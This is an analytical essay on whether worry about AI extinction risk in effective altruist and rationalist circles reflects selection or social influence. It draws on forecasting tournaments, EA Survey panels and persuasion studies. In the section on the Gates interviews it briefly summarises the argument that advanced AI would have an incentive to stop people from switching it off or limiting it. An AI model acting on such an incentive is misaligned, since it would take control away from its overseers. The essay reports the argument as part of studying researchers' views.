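If a view survives weeks of skilled opposition, the person seems likely to have held it before joining their social network. On this reasoning, if two months of argument can't raise a sceptic's risk estimate from 0.10% to even 0.2%, it is hard to see how conversation in a Berkeley office could raise anyone's to 25%, so the networks must have attracted people who were already worried.

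The problem is that the participants' views were already settled. The organisers chose them because they disagreed widely and could defend their positions well, whereas the people a network might influence are newcomers, often students, many of whom have never thought about the question. A concerned participant who had absorbed a 25% estimate from colleagues over five years would have behaved in these calls just like one who had reached it alone at sixteen.

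The project also involved far less contact than a job at an AI safety organisation. Eighty hours is two working weeks, and a new employee will have spent that long with worried colleagues before the end of the first month. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and a project of this length couldn't have provided such evidence.

The kind of contact also differed. Participants were paid by the hour to talk to strangers at scheduled times, as members of opposing camps. No one's job, friendships or reputation in their own community depended on agreeing with the other side, and the concerned participants could still talk to their usual colleagues between calls. The answers about peers suggest that this difference matters a good deal. If people listen mainly to those they already trust, influence could be strong within each camp and almost absent between them, and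 the study would still have produced the same results.

The stalemate weakens two particular claims, though it doesn't favour selection over influence in general. One is that outsiders are unworried because they don't know the arguments, which Field's survey of researchers had made plausible. The sceptics in 2023 could restate most of the arguments, and their final estimate was still 0.12%. But they had already considered the question and rejected high estimates, so a machine learning researcher who has never encountered the arguments might respond differently.

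The results also weaken the claim that the case for worry persuades whoever hears it. In both projects, the worried side's median fell by more percentage points than the other side's changed. If influence did produce the networks' high estimates, the worried members' advantage probably came from prestige, friendship or jobs, or from arguments that work on people who are already half convinced.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this reflects badly on the arguments. One held that a complicated case that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably a bad one, and that AI safety researchers have more to lose by admitting this because their work would matter less. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Both points are reasonable, but the second only explains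 why the case is complicated and gives no reason to believe it.

### The 2026 panel

Superforecasters take some AI risks seriously. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, they gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the general public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. The causes they mentioned most were cyberattacks and faults that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

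The panel also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's published highlights give only the experts' median forecasts, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

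In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, without assuming anything about AI progress. The 2026 experts gave a lower probability even when they assumed that AI would match the best humans by 2030. Four years of using chatbots may have reassured people, but the tournament may also have drawn unusually worried experts.

In both earlier projects, the two groups' estimates differed by a larger ratio for more severe outcomes. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100 and eight times for extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity at 32% and the sceptics put it at 1%, and the ratio was far larger for existential catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything would stop a serious accident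 from growing, and no AI accident so far has been large enough to test that.

### Superforecasters as a baseline

If superforecasters were neutral, their 0.38% would show how far estimates within the networks had strayed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the outcomes with the forecasts. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

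| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same burst of progress contributed to all four, and each result alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

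That counts against superforecasters as judges of AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' view of the pace of progress might multiply their estimate by four or five, but the experts' estimate would still be several times higher.

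Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. The experts were better at forecasting results on mathematics benchmarks, but the data don't show that this makes their extinction forecasts more trustworthy.

The superforecasters' mistake on AI may come from the habit that earned them their title, which is expecting little to change. This usually works. A rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters in the tournament, because most of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one online competition between superforecasters and other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Such contests are also a form of selection. They favor people whose instincts suit a stable world and short horizons,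 and who could therefore be too calm about a technology that changes quickly.

Superforecasters are also a community. They share an online forum, and Hadshar describes them as a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In the tournament they were better than the experts at predicting other people's answers, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The participants who were best at this task gave especially low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. The institute suggests that people with this skill may be more accurate in general. The skill might equally reflect familiarity with what superforecasters think, in which case it is no reason to give the low estimates more weight.

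Other outsiders give different answers. Members of the public whom the institute recruited online put AI extinction by 2100 at 2%, more than five times the superforecasters' figure, but they gave much lower estimates once they saw the odds of other rare events. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. Leaving aside differences in wording, the summit leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure, 12 times the public's and 5 times the machine learning researchers'. Selection or influence would therefore have a much smaller gap to explain if the leaders are compared with machine learning researchers than if they are compared with superforecasters.

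More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

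## Repeated surveys of the effective altruism and rationalist communities

The forecasting projects followed people for a few months at most. The EA Survey, a questionnaire for effective altruists, has run every year or two since 2014, so it covers a decade of opinion inside the networks. In its regular question on AI, respondents rate about a dozen causes, including reducing risks from AI, from 1 (should get no resources) to 5 (should be the top priority).

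AI has risen steadily on this scale, with about 45% of respondents rating it a top or near-top priority in 2017 and about 70% in 2024. Global health and poverty led by a wide margin in 2015 but is now roughly level with AI. But each wave has a different set of respondents, so the rise could come from new recruits, departures or changes of mind.

### People who answered twice

Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched scrambled email addresses to find 184 people who had taken the survey in both 2015 and 2017. They counted how many had moved a cause into or out of the top two points of the scale. For AI, 36 people (19.57%) moved it in, 7 (3.8%) moved it out, and the other 141 did neither.

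Careless answers and passing moods also make people cross a line, but they should move about as many people down as up. The usual test for paired answers therefore leaves out the 141 people who did not cross and compares the 36 who moved one way with the 7 who moved the other. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total: (36 − 7)² / 43 ≈ 19.6. If moves in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in twenty and reach 19.6 about once in 100,000. The table applies the same test to the other shifts that Hurford and Barnett reported for AI and global poverty.

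| Rating | Moved up | Moved down | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | 19.6 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Global poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Global poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | 12.5 |

The clear results, in the first and last rows, are that many members came to see AI as one of the most important causes and many stopped putting poverty first. The evidence that they put AI first instead is weaker, since a split of 24 to 13 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even at face value, AI's net gain of 11 first-place rankings is less than half of the 24 that poverty lost.

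Selection alone can't explain the first row, because these people had already joined when they first answered. The net gain was 29 people, or 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This is a rare direct measurement of change among people who stayed, separate from the effects of entry and exit.

The decomposition also subtracts any change among outsiders, but Hurford and Barnett had no comparison group of outsiders. AI was in the news throughout the period, including in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. So the views of a matched group of charity donors or philosophy graduates might have shifted in the same direction.

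Machine learning researchers are a crude comparison group. They saw at least as much AI news as effective altruists did, yet AI Impacts recorded the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If news alone had caused the rise in the EA Survey, the researchers' answers would probably have shifted too. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers, unlike the EA Survey's respondents, were estimating risk, and a median at a round number can stay the same even when many answers change.

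The panel also leaves out most members, since its 184 people are roughly an eighth of those who rated causes in 2017. Attrition can't create a change in someone who answered both surveys, but it can affect whose changes are counted. Members who came to rate AI lower after 2015 may well have lost interest in the movement too and skipped the next survey. The whole gain would disappear if, among the people missing from the panel, those who had come to rate AI lower outnumbered those who had come to rate it higher by 29.

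### Priorities and risk estimates

Someone can come to rank AI as their top cause without changing their estimate of AI risk. A person who has always put the risk at 5% might decide that future generations matter as much as the present one, or learn how few people work on the problem. This may have happened in the panel, where support for far-future causes other than AI also grew, by a net 14 people. Greater concern for the distant future would explain that growth more readily than new beliefs about AI would.

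People can also believe the risk is substantial without wanting to prioritize it. In a survey at New York University, 938 students read a short introduction to existential risk that included Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe this century. Just over half (51.3%) then put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% or more, though the estimate they had just read surely influenced their answers. Of those who answered 10% or more, 47.9% did not think that reducing such risks should be a global priority.

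So the 16-point gain in the panel is compatible with a large rise in members' risk estimates, a small one or none. Higher estimates presumably make people favour AI work more, so risk estimates and support for AI work probably rose together to some extent. The EA Survey can show that members changed their minds about what matters most, but this is only indirect evidence about why the networks are worried.

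### What members remember

In 2019 Rethink Charity, which then ran the survey, asked people whether they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said they did. Among the 784 who described their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change.

The 57% figure is less informative than it looks, because most switchers will leave whichever cause was most popular to begin with, even if they choose the new one at random. The net flow matters more, but the survey did not ask switchers which cause they now favoured. The analysts inferred this from another question, in which all respondents picked one of five broad areas. Of the switchers, 53% picked the long-term future, the area that includes AI. At most 32% can have started there, because the rest originally favoured poverty or climate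 change. The net movement towards the long-term future was therefore at least 21% of switchers, or about 9% of all respondents.

In the same answers, 55% of the people who picked the long-term future in 2019 had changed cause since joining, so about 45% seem to have arrived with that priority. Both figures depend on memory. Some of the 55% may only have moved from one long-term cause to another, such as from nuclear war to AI, and some of the 45% had probably read the networks' blogs for years before they counted themselves as involved. Even so, neither arriving with the priority nor adopting it later looks negligible.

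People who switched causes also moved to a range of new ones. Among those who had started with poverty and now named a single top priority, AI was the most common choice, but well under half chose it. If everyone had faced the same pressure to worry about AI, their choices should have been more concentrated. Switching also depended little on how long people had been involved, which averaged 3.6 years for switchers and 3.2 for everyone else.

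Hurford and Barnett suggested that more exposure to the movement makes people more inclined to support AI safety, using length of membership as evidence. In 2017, about half of the people who had joined by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with a smaller share of later recruits.

A gap between old and new members in these surveys need not mean that anyone changed their views, because the intakes differed, as with the economics students in Brussels. In the 2015 survey, newcomers gave global poverty lower priority than veterans did, but in the 2017 survey they gave it higher priority. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* adds that newer members were less likely to belong to LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Once the analysts accounted for this, the date when someone first heard of effective altruism was only weakly related to their priorities.

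### Engagement

Respondents' level of engagement predicts their priorities much better than how long they have been involved. The survey measures engagement on a five-point scale, from having heard of effective altruism to roles such as leading a local group or working for one of the movement's organisations. In 2020, support for longtermist causes (those that aim to protect the distant future, including AI safety) rose with each step up the scale. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to causes that help people today. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

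The 2024 results from about 1,850 people show the same pattern. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher and global poverty and climate change lower. They would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged.

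That is a gap of nine points between two groups that would both spread their money widely. Even the strongest predictor can be fairly weak. In 2018 and 2019, models that included group memberships, demographics and routes into the movement explained at most 17% of the variation in priorities, so the survey doesn't record most of what leads one effective altruist to favour AI and another to favour malaria nets.

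A reader of the 2018 results asked whether engagement makes people favour AI as a cause or whether people who already favour it engage more. One of the analysts replied that several mechanisms probably operate at once and may reinforce each other: people change their views as they become involved, those who favour other causes drop out, and some third factor drives both involvement and interest in AI. The analyst wrote that nobody could say how much each contributed without data that followed individuals over time.

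The panel and the 2019 recollections support the first mechanism, since both include people who changed after joining. Highly engaged respondents were also more likely to say they had switched causes. But the 2020 data make it unlikely that people absorb these priorities slowly. Engagement predicted priorities even among people who had joined in the same year, and extra years in the movement made little difference at a given level of engagement. If involvement changes minds, it seems to do so fairly quickly, perhaps when someone takes a job or starts going to conferences.

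People who already prioritise AI risk would also plausibly become more engaged because more jobs are open to them. Working for an effective altruist organisation puts someone at the top of the engagement scale almost by definition, and the networks' funding has increasingly gone to AI. A member whose main concern is climate change will find few such jobs. In 2019, around 30% of respondents named the lack of suitable jobs as a barrier to getting more involved. This kind of selection would link engagement to prioritising AI risk even if conferences and colleagues never persuaded anyone.

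One finding counts against a strong version of this account. If it were right, people who discover effective altruism through LessWrong, where AI has always been a central topic, would be unusually likely to become highly engaged. However, Rethink Priorities found few differences in engagement in 2019 between people who had first heard of the movement from different sources. The exceptions were personal contacts and local groups, which had introduced a larger share of the highly engaged. That is consistent with friends drawing people in, and friends can also change people's minds.

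### Who leaves

People who have lost interest in effective altruism seldom fill in long questionnaires about it, so the survey is poor at tracking those who leave. There are signs that many do leave. Rethink Charity noticed that far fewer respondents in 2019 than in 2018 reported having joined between 2015 and 2017, and suggested that many members drop out within one to three years. In the 2019 survey, 72% of respondents who knew more than ten effective altruists well enough to ask a favour also knew someone who had disengaged.

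Some members do become less interested in the movement because of its focus on AI. In 2019, 18% of respondents said their interest had fallen over the past year. Their most common explanation was being too busy (17.7%), followed by a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's (11.7%). Some of the second group complained that one cause dominated. A mismatch of causes had therefore reduced the interest of at most about 40 of the more than 1,900 respondents, though this counts only people still willing to answer the survey.

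The complaint was more prominent four years later, in a smaller survey that the organisers ran in the winter of 2023–24. This was a year after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest funders. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason, and 18% complained about scandals. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% had become more engaged.

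One commenter on the 2020 results claimed to know many people who had lost interest because the movement kept replacing concrete good works with what they saw as "motivated speculation". The analyst of the 2018 results had heard many people talk about leaving for such reasons but didn't know anyone who had left. Both accounts are anecdotes, and they differ partly because people who threaten to leave are easier to notice than people who drift away.

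Exit, the third mechanism, would have to be large to explain the rise on its own. If 45% of members favoured AI in 2017 and nobody joined or changed their mind afterwards, about 65% of the other members would have had to leave for the share to reach 70% by 2024, even if every supporter of AI stayed. If 30% of the supporters also left, which is more realistic, about 75% of the others would have had to leave. By comparison, if members changed their minds at half the pace of the 2015–2017 panel, the share would rise by about 28 points in seven years, slightly more than the actual 25-point rise.

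Members' stated plans show little sign of such lopsided departures. In 2024, people who rated AI highly were more satisfied with the community, but barely more likely to expect to be involved in three years. People who rated climate change more highly were slightly less likely to expect to stay. Plans are a poor guide to behaviour, and the respondents were all people who had not yet left. Still, departures seem to have contributed to the rise in AI's rating but are unlikely to be the main cause.

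The effect of new recruits is harder to rule out. Many of the 2024 respondents had joined since 2017, some of them after ChatGPT made AI risk a familiar topic, and they may already have been worried about AI when they joined. Following the same respondents through those later years would settle much of this. The organisers have matched individual respondents between the 2022 survey and its 2023 follow-up in order to study satisfaction, so they could in principle do the same for ratings of AI.

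### Who is inclined to join

If selection at entry matters, some people should think like effective altruists before they have heard of the movement. Researchers looked for such people in the survey of 938 students at New York University. Only 7.4% of the students could explain what effective altruism was. After everyone had read a one-page introduction, the researchers classed 8.8% as especially sympathetic because they agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two traits the researchers had linked to the movement. These traits were a focus on effectiveness and "expansive altruism", which is a willingness to help people far away.

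Only 14.5% of the sympathetic students had known about effective altruism beforehand, so the rest can't knowingly have picked up their attitudes from its members. The same traits were also associated with the view that existential risk should be among the world's most important problems. These traits are therefore a measured version of the hidden trait that Shalizi and Thomas warned about.

The study is limited as evidence about AI because its introduction to existential risk covered threats to humanity in general, and students who like one idealistic text may simply tend to like others. Prior knowledge of effective altruism correlated only very weakly with agreement (0.07).

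Few people who sympathise with effective altruism join the movement. The researchers estimated that about 0.4% of the university's students had taken part in its effective altruism group, or roughly one participant for every twenty sympathisers. Only two people signed up for the movement's newsletter with a New York University address while the survey was running. Other factors must affect which sympathisers become members, and these could include a friend, a blog or an unusual willingness to act on abstract arguments. If those factors are also associated with worry about AI, selection could be much stronger than the student survey suggests.

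In the 2023–24 survey, 57.2% of members thought it at least probable that they would have become involved even if the movement had ignored the causes they cared about most at the time, while 31.5% thought they probably would not have. So perhaps a third of members came for a particular cause. As the movement put more emphasis on AI, it would have attracted more people who cared about AI and fewer who cared about other causes.

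Members' priorities differed according to how they first became involved. In 2018, those who had come through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, were more likely to put global poverty first and less likely to put AI first. People who had come through personal contacts or 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, showed the opposite pattern. By 2018–2019, 80,000 Hours had become the largest source of new members, introducing 17% of them. If recruitment shifted from Giving What We Can to 80,000 Hours, which sends people into AI safety, the movement's average rating of AI would rise even if nobody's views changed after joining.

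One of Ballan's findings may point to another trait of this kind. In 2024, people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. Members may learn this attitude from one another, but distrust of mainstream opinion is also a plausible reason to join a group that holds an unusual view, particularly in the years when few prominent scientists shared it.

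### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten readers

Effective altruists who also belong to LessWrong stand out from other respondents in every survey wave that recorded LessWrong membership. In 2019, their odds of giving AI top priority were 2.5 times those of other respondents, after Rethink Charity adjusted for the other variables it measured. When respondents had to pick one broad area, LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick the long-term future, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to do so.

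LessWrong could have this association because its essays persuade people or because they appeal to people who already find such arguments natural. The rationalists' own surveys might help to separate these explanations, as they reach readers who have no connection with effective altruism. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls its demographic questions "our best view into who's using the site". In an earlier census, 540 people said whether they had taken part before, and 166 of them had. If those people's answers could be linked across censuses, they would form a panel almost as large as Hurford and Barnett's.

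Without that link, comparing long-standing readers with new ones would have the same problem as comparing veterans with newcomers in the EA Survey. People who have read the site for ten years have had more time to be persuaded, but they are also the ones who didn't get bored and leave, and they discovered the site when it was smaller and odder.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten also answer a regular survey, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) compares some answers with those from 2022 and 2024. The readership changes between surveys, so these comparisons have the same weakness as comparisons between waves of the EA Survey.

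### The Bay Area and Oxford

The contrast between the Bay Area and everywhere else was clearest in the 2017 survey, in which 62% of Bay Area respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44% elsewhere. But fewer than one in ten of the people who put AI first lived in the Bay Area. Its residents made up about 9% of respondents in a typical survey from that period, so if they had rated AI as other members did, the overall share rating it a top or near-top priority would have been less than two points lower.

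Later comparisons between cities have mostly shown the same pattern. In 2019, Bay Area respondents rated AI and global poverty highest, while Oxford respondents rated research on choosing between causes highest, followed by AI and biosecurity. Respondents in New York, Boston and Sydney rated poverty and climate change highest. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* tested the differences formally and found that the Bay Area rated AI higher than Chicago and the smaller cities did, and that Oxford rated it higher than Chicago did. It found differences in only these three of the 36 possible pairs, but some cities had so few respondents (Oxford had 44 in 2019) that the survey could have detected only large differences.

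Respondents in Oxford were also the most engaged in 2020, and those in the Bay Area and London were more engaged than those in the smaller cities. The tests did not adjust for engagement, which is associated with a higher rating of AI everywhere, so part of the apparent effect of place may only reflect how many people in Oxford and Berkeley work for the movement.

If living in the Bay Area does change people's views on AI risk, it probably happens more through offices, shared houses and parties than through official local groups. In 2018 only about a quarter of Bay Area respondents belonged to such a group, compared with a majority in Oxford and Boston, and membership was still low in 2024.

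National figures fit the idea of hubs less well. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that 20.3% of American respondents made AI a top priority, barely more than the 19.3% in the whole sample. The figure was 21.6% in Germany, which has no comparable hub, and only 14.0% in Britain, home of the Oxford institute. Almost half of British respondents had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which began in Oxford, so Britain's early recruits may have joined a movement that was mainly about poverty.

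By 2024 the order had reversed, and British respondents gave AI a relatively higher priority than Americans did. A national gap that can reverse within six years is unlikely to come from deep-rooted differences between the two countries. Changes in recruitment, in what the leading organisations promote, or in who moves where could all happen fast enough to explain it.

The *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.1% of respondents in Britain had come from another country, as had 12.4% of those in the United States and 62% of those in Switzerland. This movement allows a simple version of the test that Cantoni and Pons applied to American voters. Researchers could check whether Germans who moved to Britain rate AI more like the British or more like the Germans who stayed at home. They would also need the movers' ratings from before they left, which earlier waves of the survey may contain for some of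 them.

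## Experiments and before-and-after studies of persuasion

Members of the networks mostly hear the arguments for AI risk from friends and colleagues, so surveys of members can't separate the effect of the arguments from the influence of the people making them. Persuasion studies can separate the two better because they present the arguments to people outside the networks. Participants then report whether their views have changed, or researchers compare them with people who read something else.

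### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk lasted 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that people gave on their phones before and after the event.

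The main question repeated one that AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". People picked one of seven ranges. Of the 89 who answered both times, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 did not change range. The test applied earlier to effective altruists who answered twice gives (29 − 6)² / 35 ≈ 15.1, and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

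The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so they can overstate the change.

Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
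| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it means little. The rest of the pattern fits the forecasting projects, in which months of argument barely moved people with settled views. The survey may exaggerate the pattern, though, because it asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone whom Soares had just impressed might decide that they had known very little beforehand.

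Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had known a little. Kestin and Soares found that people whose risk estimates went up also tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. That may be right, but an hour with an assured speaker can make a newcomer feel surer without giving them much more evidence. If the confidence lasts, whoever reaches a newcomer first has an advantage over later speakers.

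### Who came to the talk

The audience was already very worried before the talk. Its average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among machine learning researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. The talk added 6 points, far less than the initial gap of 34. People who knew little about the arguments started about as high as everyone else, so prior study can't explain why this audience was unusual. Self-selection may explain it, since they had all chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title.

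Some of the 34 points must come from the answer format. Only one of the seven options was below 5%, and the middle one was labeled "roughly a coin flip", so the list may have raised answers, whereas the list in the 2020 survey of safety researchers may have lowered them. The instruction to imagine unimpeded companies probably also raised answers.

A second question avoids both problems because other pollsters had used identical wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but two years of news is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points between the audience and the university's students. An AI safety group that signed up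 members at the door would have been far more worried than the student body even if the talk had changed no one's mind.

The study had no control group. In most before-and-after studies, that would leave outside events as a possible explanation, but only an hour passed here, so the talk or the survey itself almost certainly caused the change. A control group would have tested how much of it was a change in belief. People who have just listened to a speaker argue for a high number may give a higher number out of politeness, or because they can see what the survey is for. Anonymous answers reduce that risk, but the speaker was also one of the study's two authors. If a second audience had spent the hour with an equally fluent sceptic and its estimates had fallen by 6 points, the sensible conclusion would be that good speakers shift an audience's estimates whichever side they argue.

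Nor do the results show whether the change survived the night, since people answered the second survey straight after the event.

### Dropouts and courses

Forty people at Harvard answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the ones who disliked what they heard. To cancel the overall rise, though, 23 more of them would have to have moved down than up, which seems unlikely given that most of the audience didn't move.

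The same calculation shows why completion rates matter for AI safety courses, university fellowships and introductory programmes on effective altruism, which run for weeks and so give people many chances to quit. Suppose 100 students start a course, and the share of finishers who are worried about AI rises by 20 points. If 90 finish, the course has gained 18 worried people, and the ten who quit couldn't cancel that even if all of them had stopped being worried. If 50 finish, the gain is ten people, and it disappears if a fifth of the 50 dropouts stopped being worried. The second case is worth taking seriously because students who find the reading unconvincing have an obvious reason to quit.

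If the students who began as the biggest sceptics move the furthest during a course, some of that movement would have happened without any teaching. A first answer to an unfamiliar question is partly arbitrary, so the people with the lowest first answers include many who happened to guess low that day. When asked again, they tend to give a more typical answer, an effect called regression to the mean. This effect can't explain the Harvard result, because starting estimates there did not predict who moved, and because the result is an average over everyone, not just those who guessed low.

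A fellowship adds a complication because its organisers choose the fellows and may later help them find jobs. A fellow who wants a reference has more reason than a stranger at a lecture to give the answer the organisers would like. Having an outside researcher ask the questions would remove much of this incentive.

### Interviews with AI researchers in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, sought people who had not asked to hear the arguments about AI risk. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. According to Gates's website *Interviews*, 92 of them came from a random selection of submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and five came from recommendations.

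*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) reports that the first 11 people whose transcripts became public received a cold email, were paid, and talked for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. Even with a random list of names, the sample may not be random, because people could ignore the email, and those who agreed to talk for an hour about the future of AI were probably more curious about it than their colleagues. Still, the interviewees are much closer to ordinary researchers than an audience for Soares is.

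Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second. The second count includes 15 people who also called the argument invalid at another point. Doubters often said that testing would catch the problem, or that nobody would design a system's goals that way. These counts do not show that the conversations persuaded anyone, because Gates had no earlier answers to compare, and about three-quarters of the interviewees had already heard of AI safety in some form.

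The follow-up is the most useful part. In late July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. That response rate, 95%, is higher than most surveys in this field achieve. Among those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

The 51% who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs can't be treated as a conversion rate, because the question didn't ask which way beliefs had moved. Of the people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. A researcher who came away with a better reason not to worry could honestly answer yes, as could one who only found the conversation interesting, and it is easy to say yes to a friendly interviewer. The study also had no comparison group, and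 five months of AI news might have changed some minds anyway.

The 15% figure is harder to fake, although a "new action" might be as small as reading an article. All 12 people who reported one had either said in the interview that they wouldn't work on alignment or given no answer. None of the 13 who had sounded interested reported a new action. That could be chance, since at the average rate only one or two of them would have. But it is a reason not to count interest expressed at the end of an interview as a change of mind.

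Gates concluded that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee "substantially influences openness to discussion, separate from the persuasiveness of the arguments". Gates suspected that an interviewer needed to be something of an insider in the researcher's world, and warned young effective altruists against treating established researchers as easily influenced versions of themselves. If that is right, even the Gates interviews measured the combined effect of the arguments and of hearing them from a friendly Stanford postdoc who knew the field.

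Field's later test had researchers read short passages instead of talking with a friendly postdoc. It found no clear change in their views, even though they generally received the passages well, Stuart Russell's most of all. Some of the contrast with 2022 must come from the difference between an hour's conversation and a short text, but much of it probably comes from the questions. Field had people rate the same statements before and after reading, whereas Gates asked them to judge whether they had been affected, which people tend to overestimate.

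### Randomised messages

Larger experiments on the general public address self-selection by randomly assigning what each participant reads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

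Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does. The result relevant to clustering is the effect of extinction headlines on belief in extinction-type risks. On a scale from 1 to 5 for whether AI will cause such outcomes or be capable of causing them, the headlines raised the average by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. On a 10-point version of the question, the average rose by 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

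Perhaps two minutes of exposure produced a small but fairly dependable effect. The effect wasn't very specific to extinction risk. In the first study, the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for everyday harms by 0.18, though the third study gave only weak support for this. Perhaps some readers absorbed an argument about losing control of AI, while others just came away feeling that AI is bad.

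An experiment that used whole articles found larger shifts in the most extreme ratings. A master's student at Oxford who posted the results under the name Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, using questions modelled on 2023 polls. All three articles explained that future AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One emphasised the danger, one emphasised promising ways to reduce it, and one shifted from the first emphasis to the second. Existential risk from AI was rated "extremely high" by 2% of the control group and 9% of those who read the article emphasising danger, or roughly 6 and 27 people.

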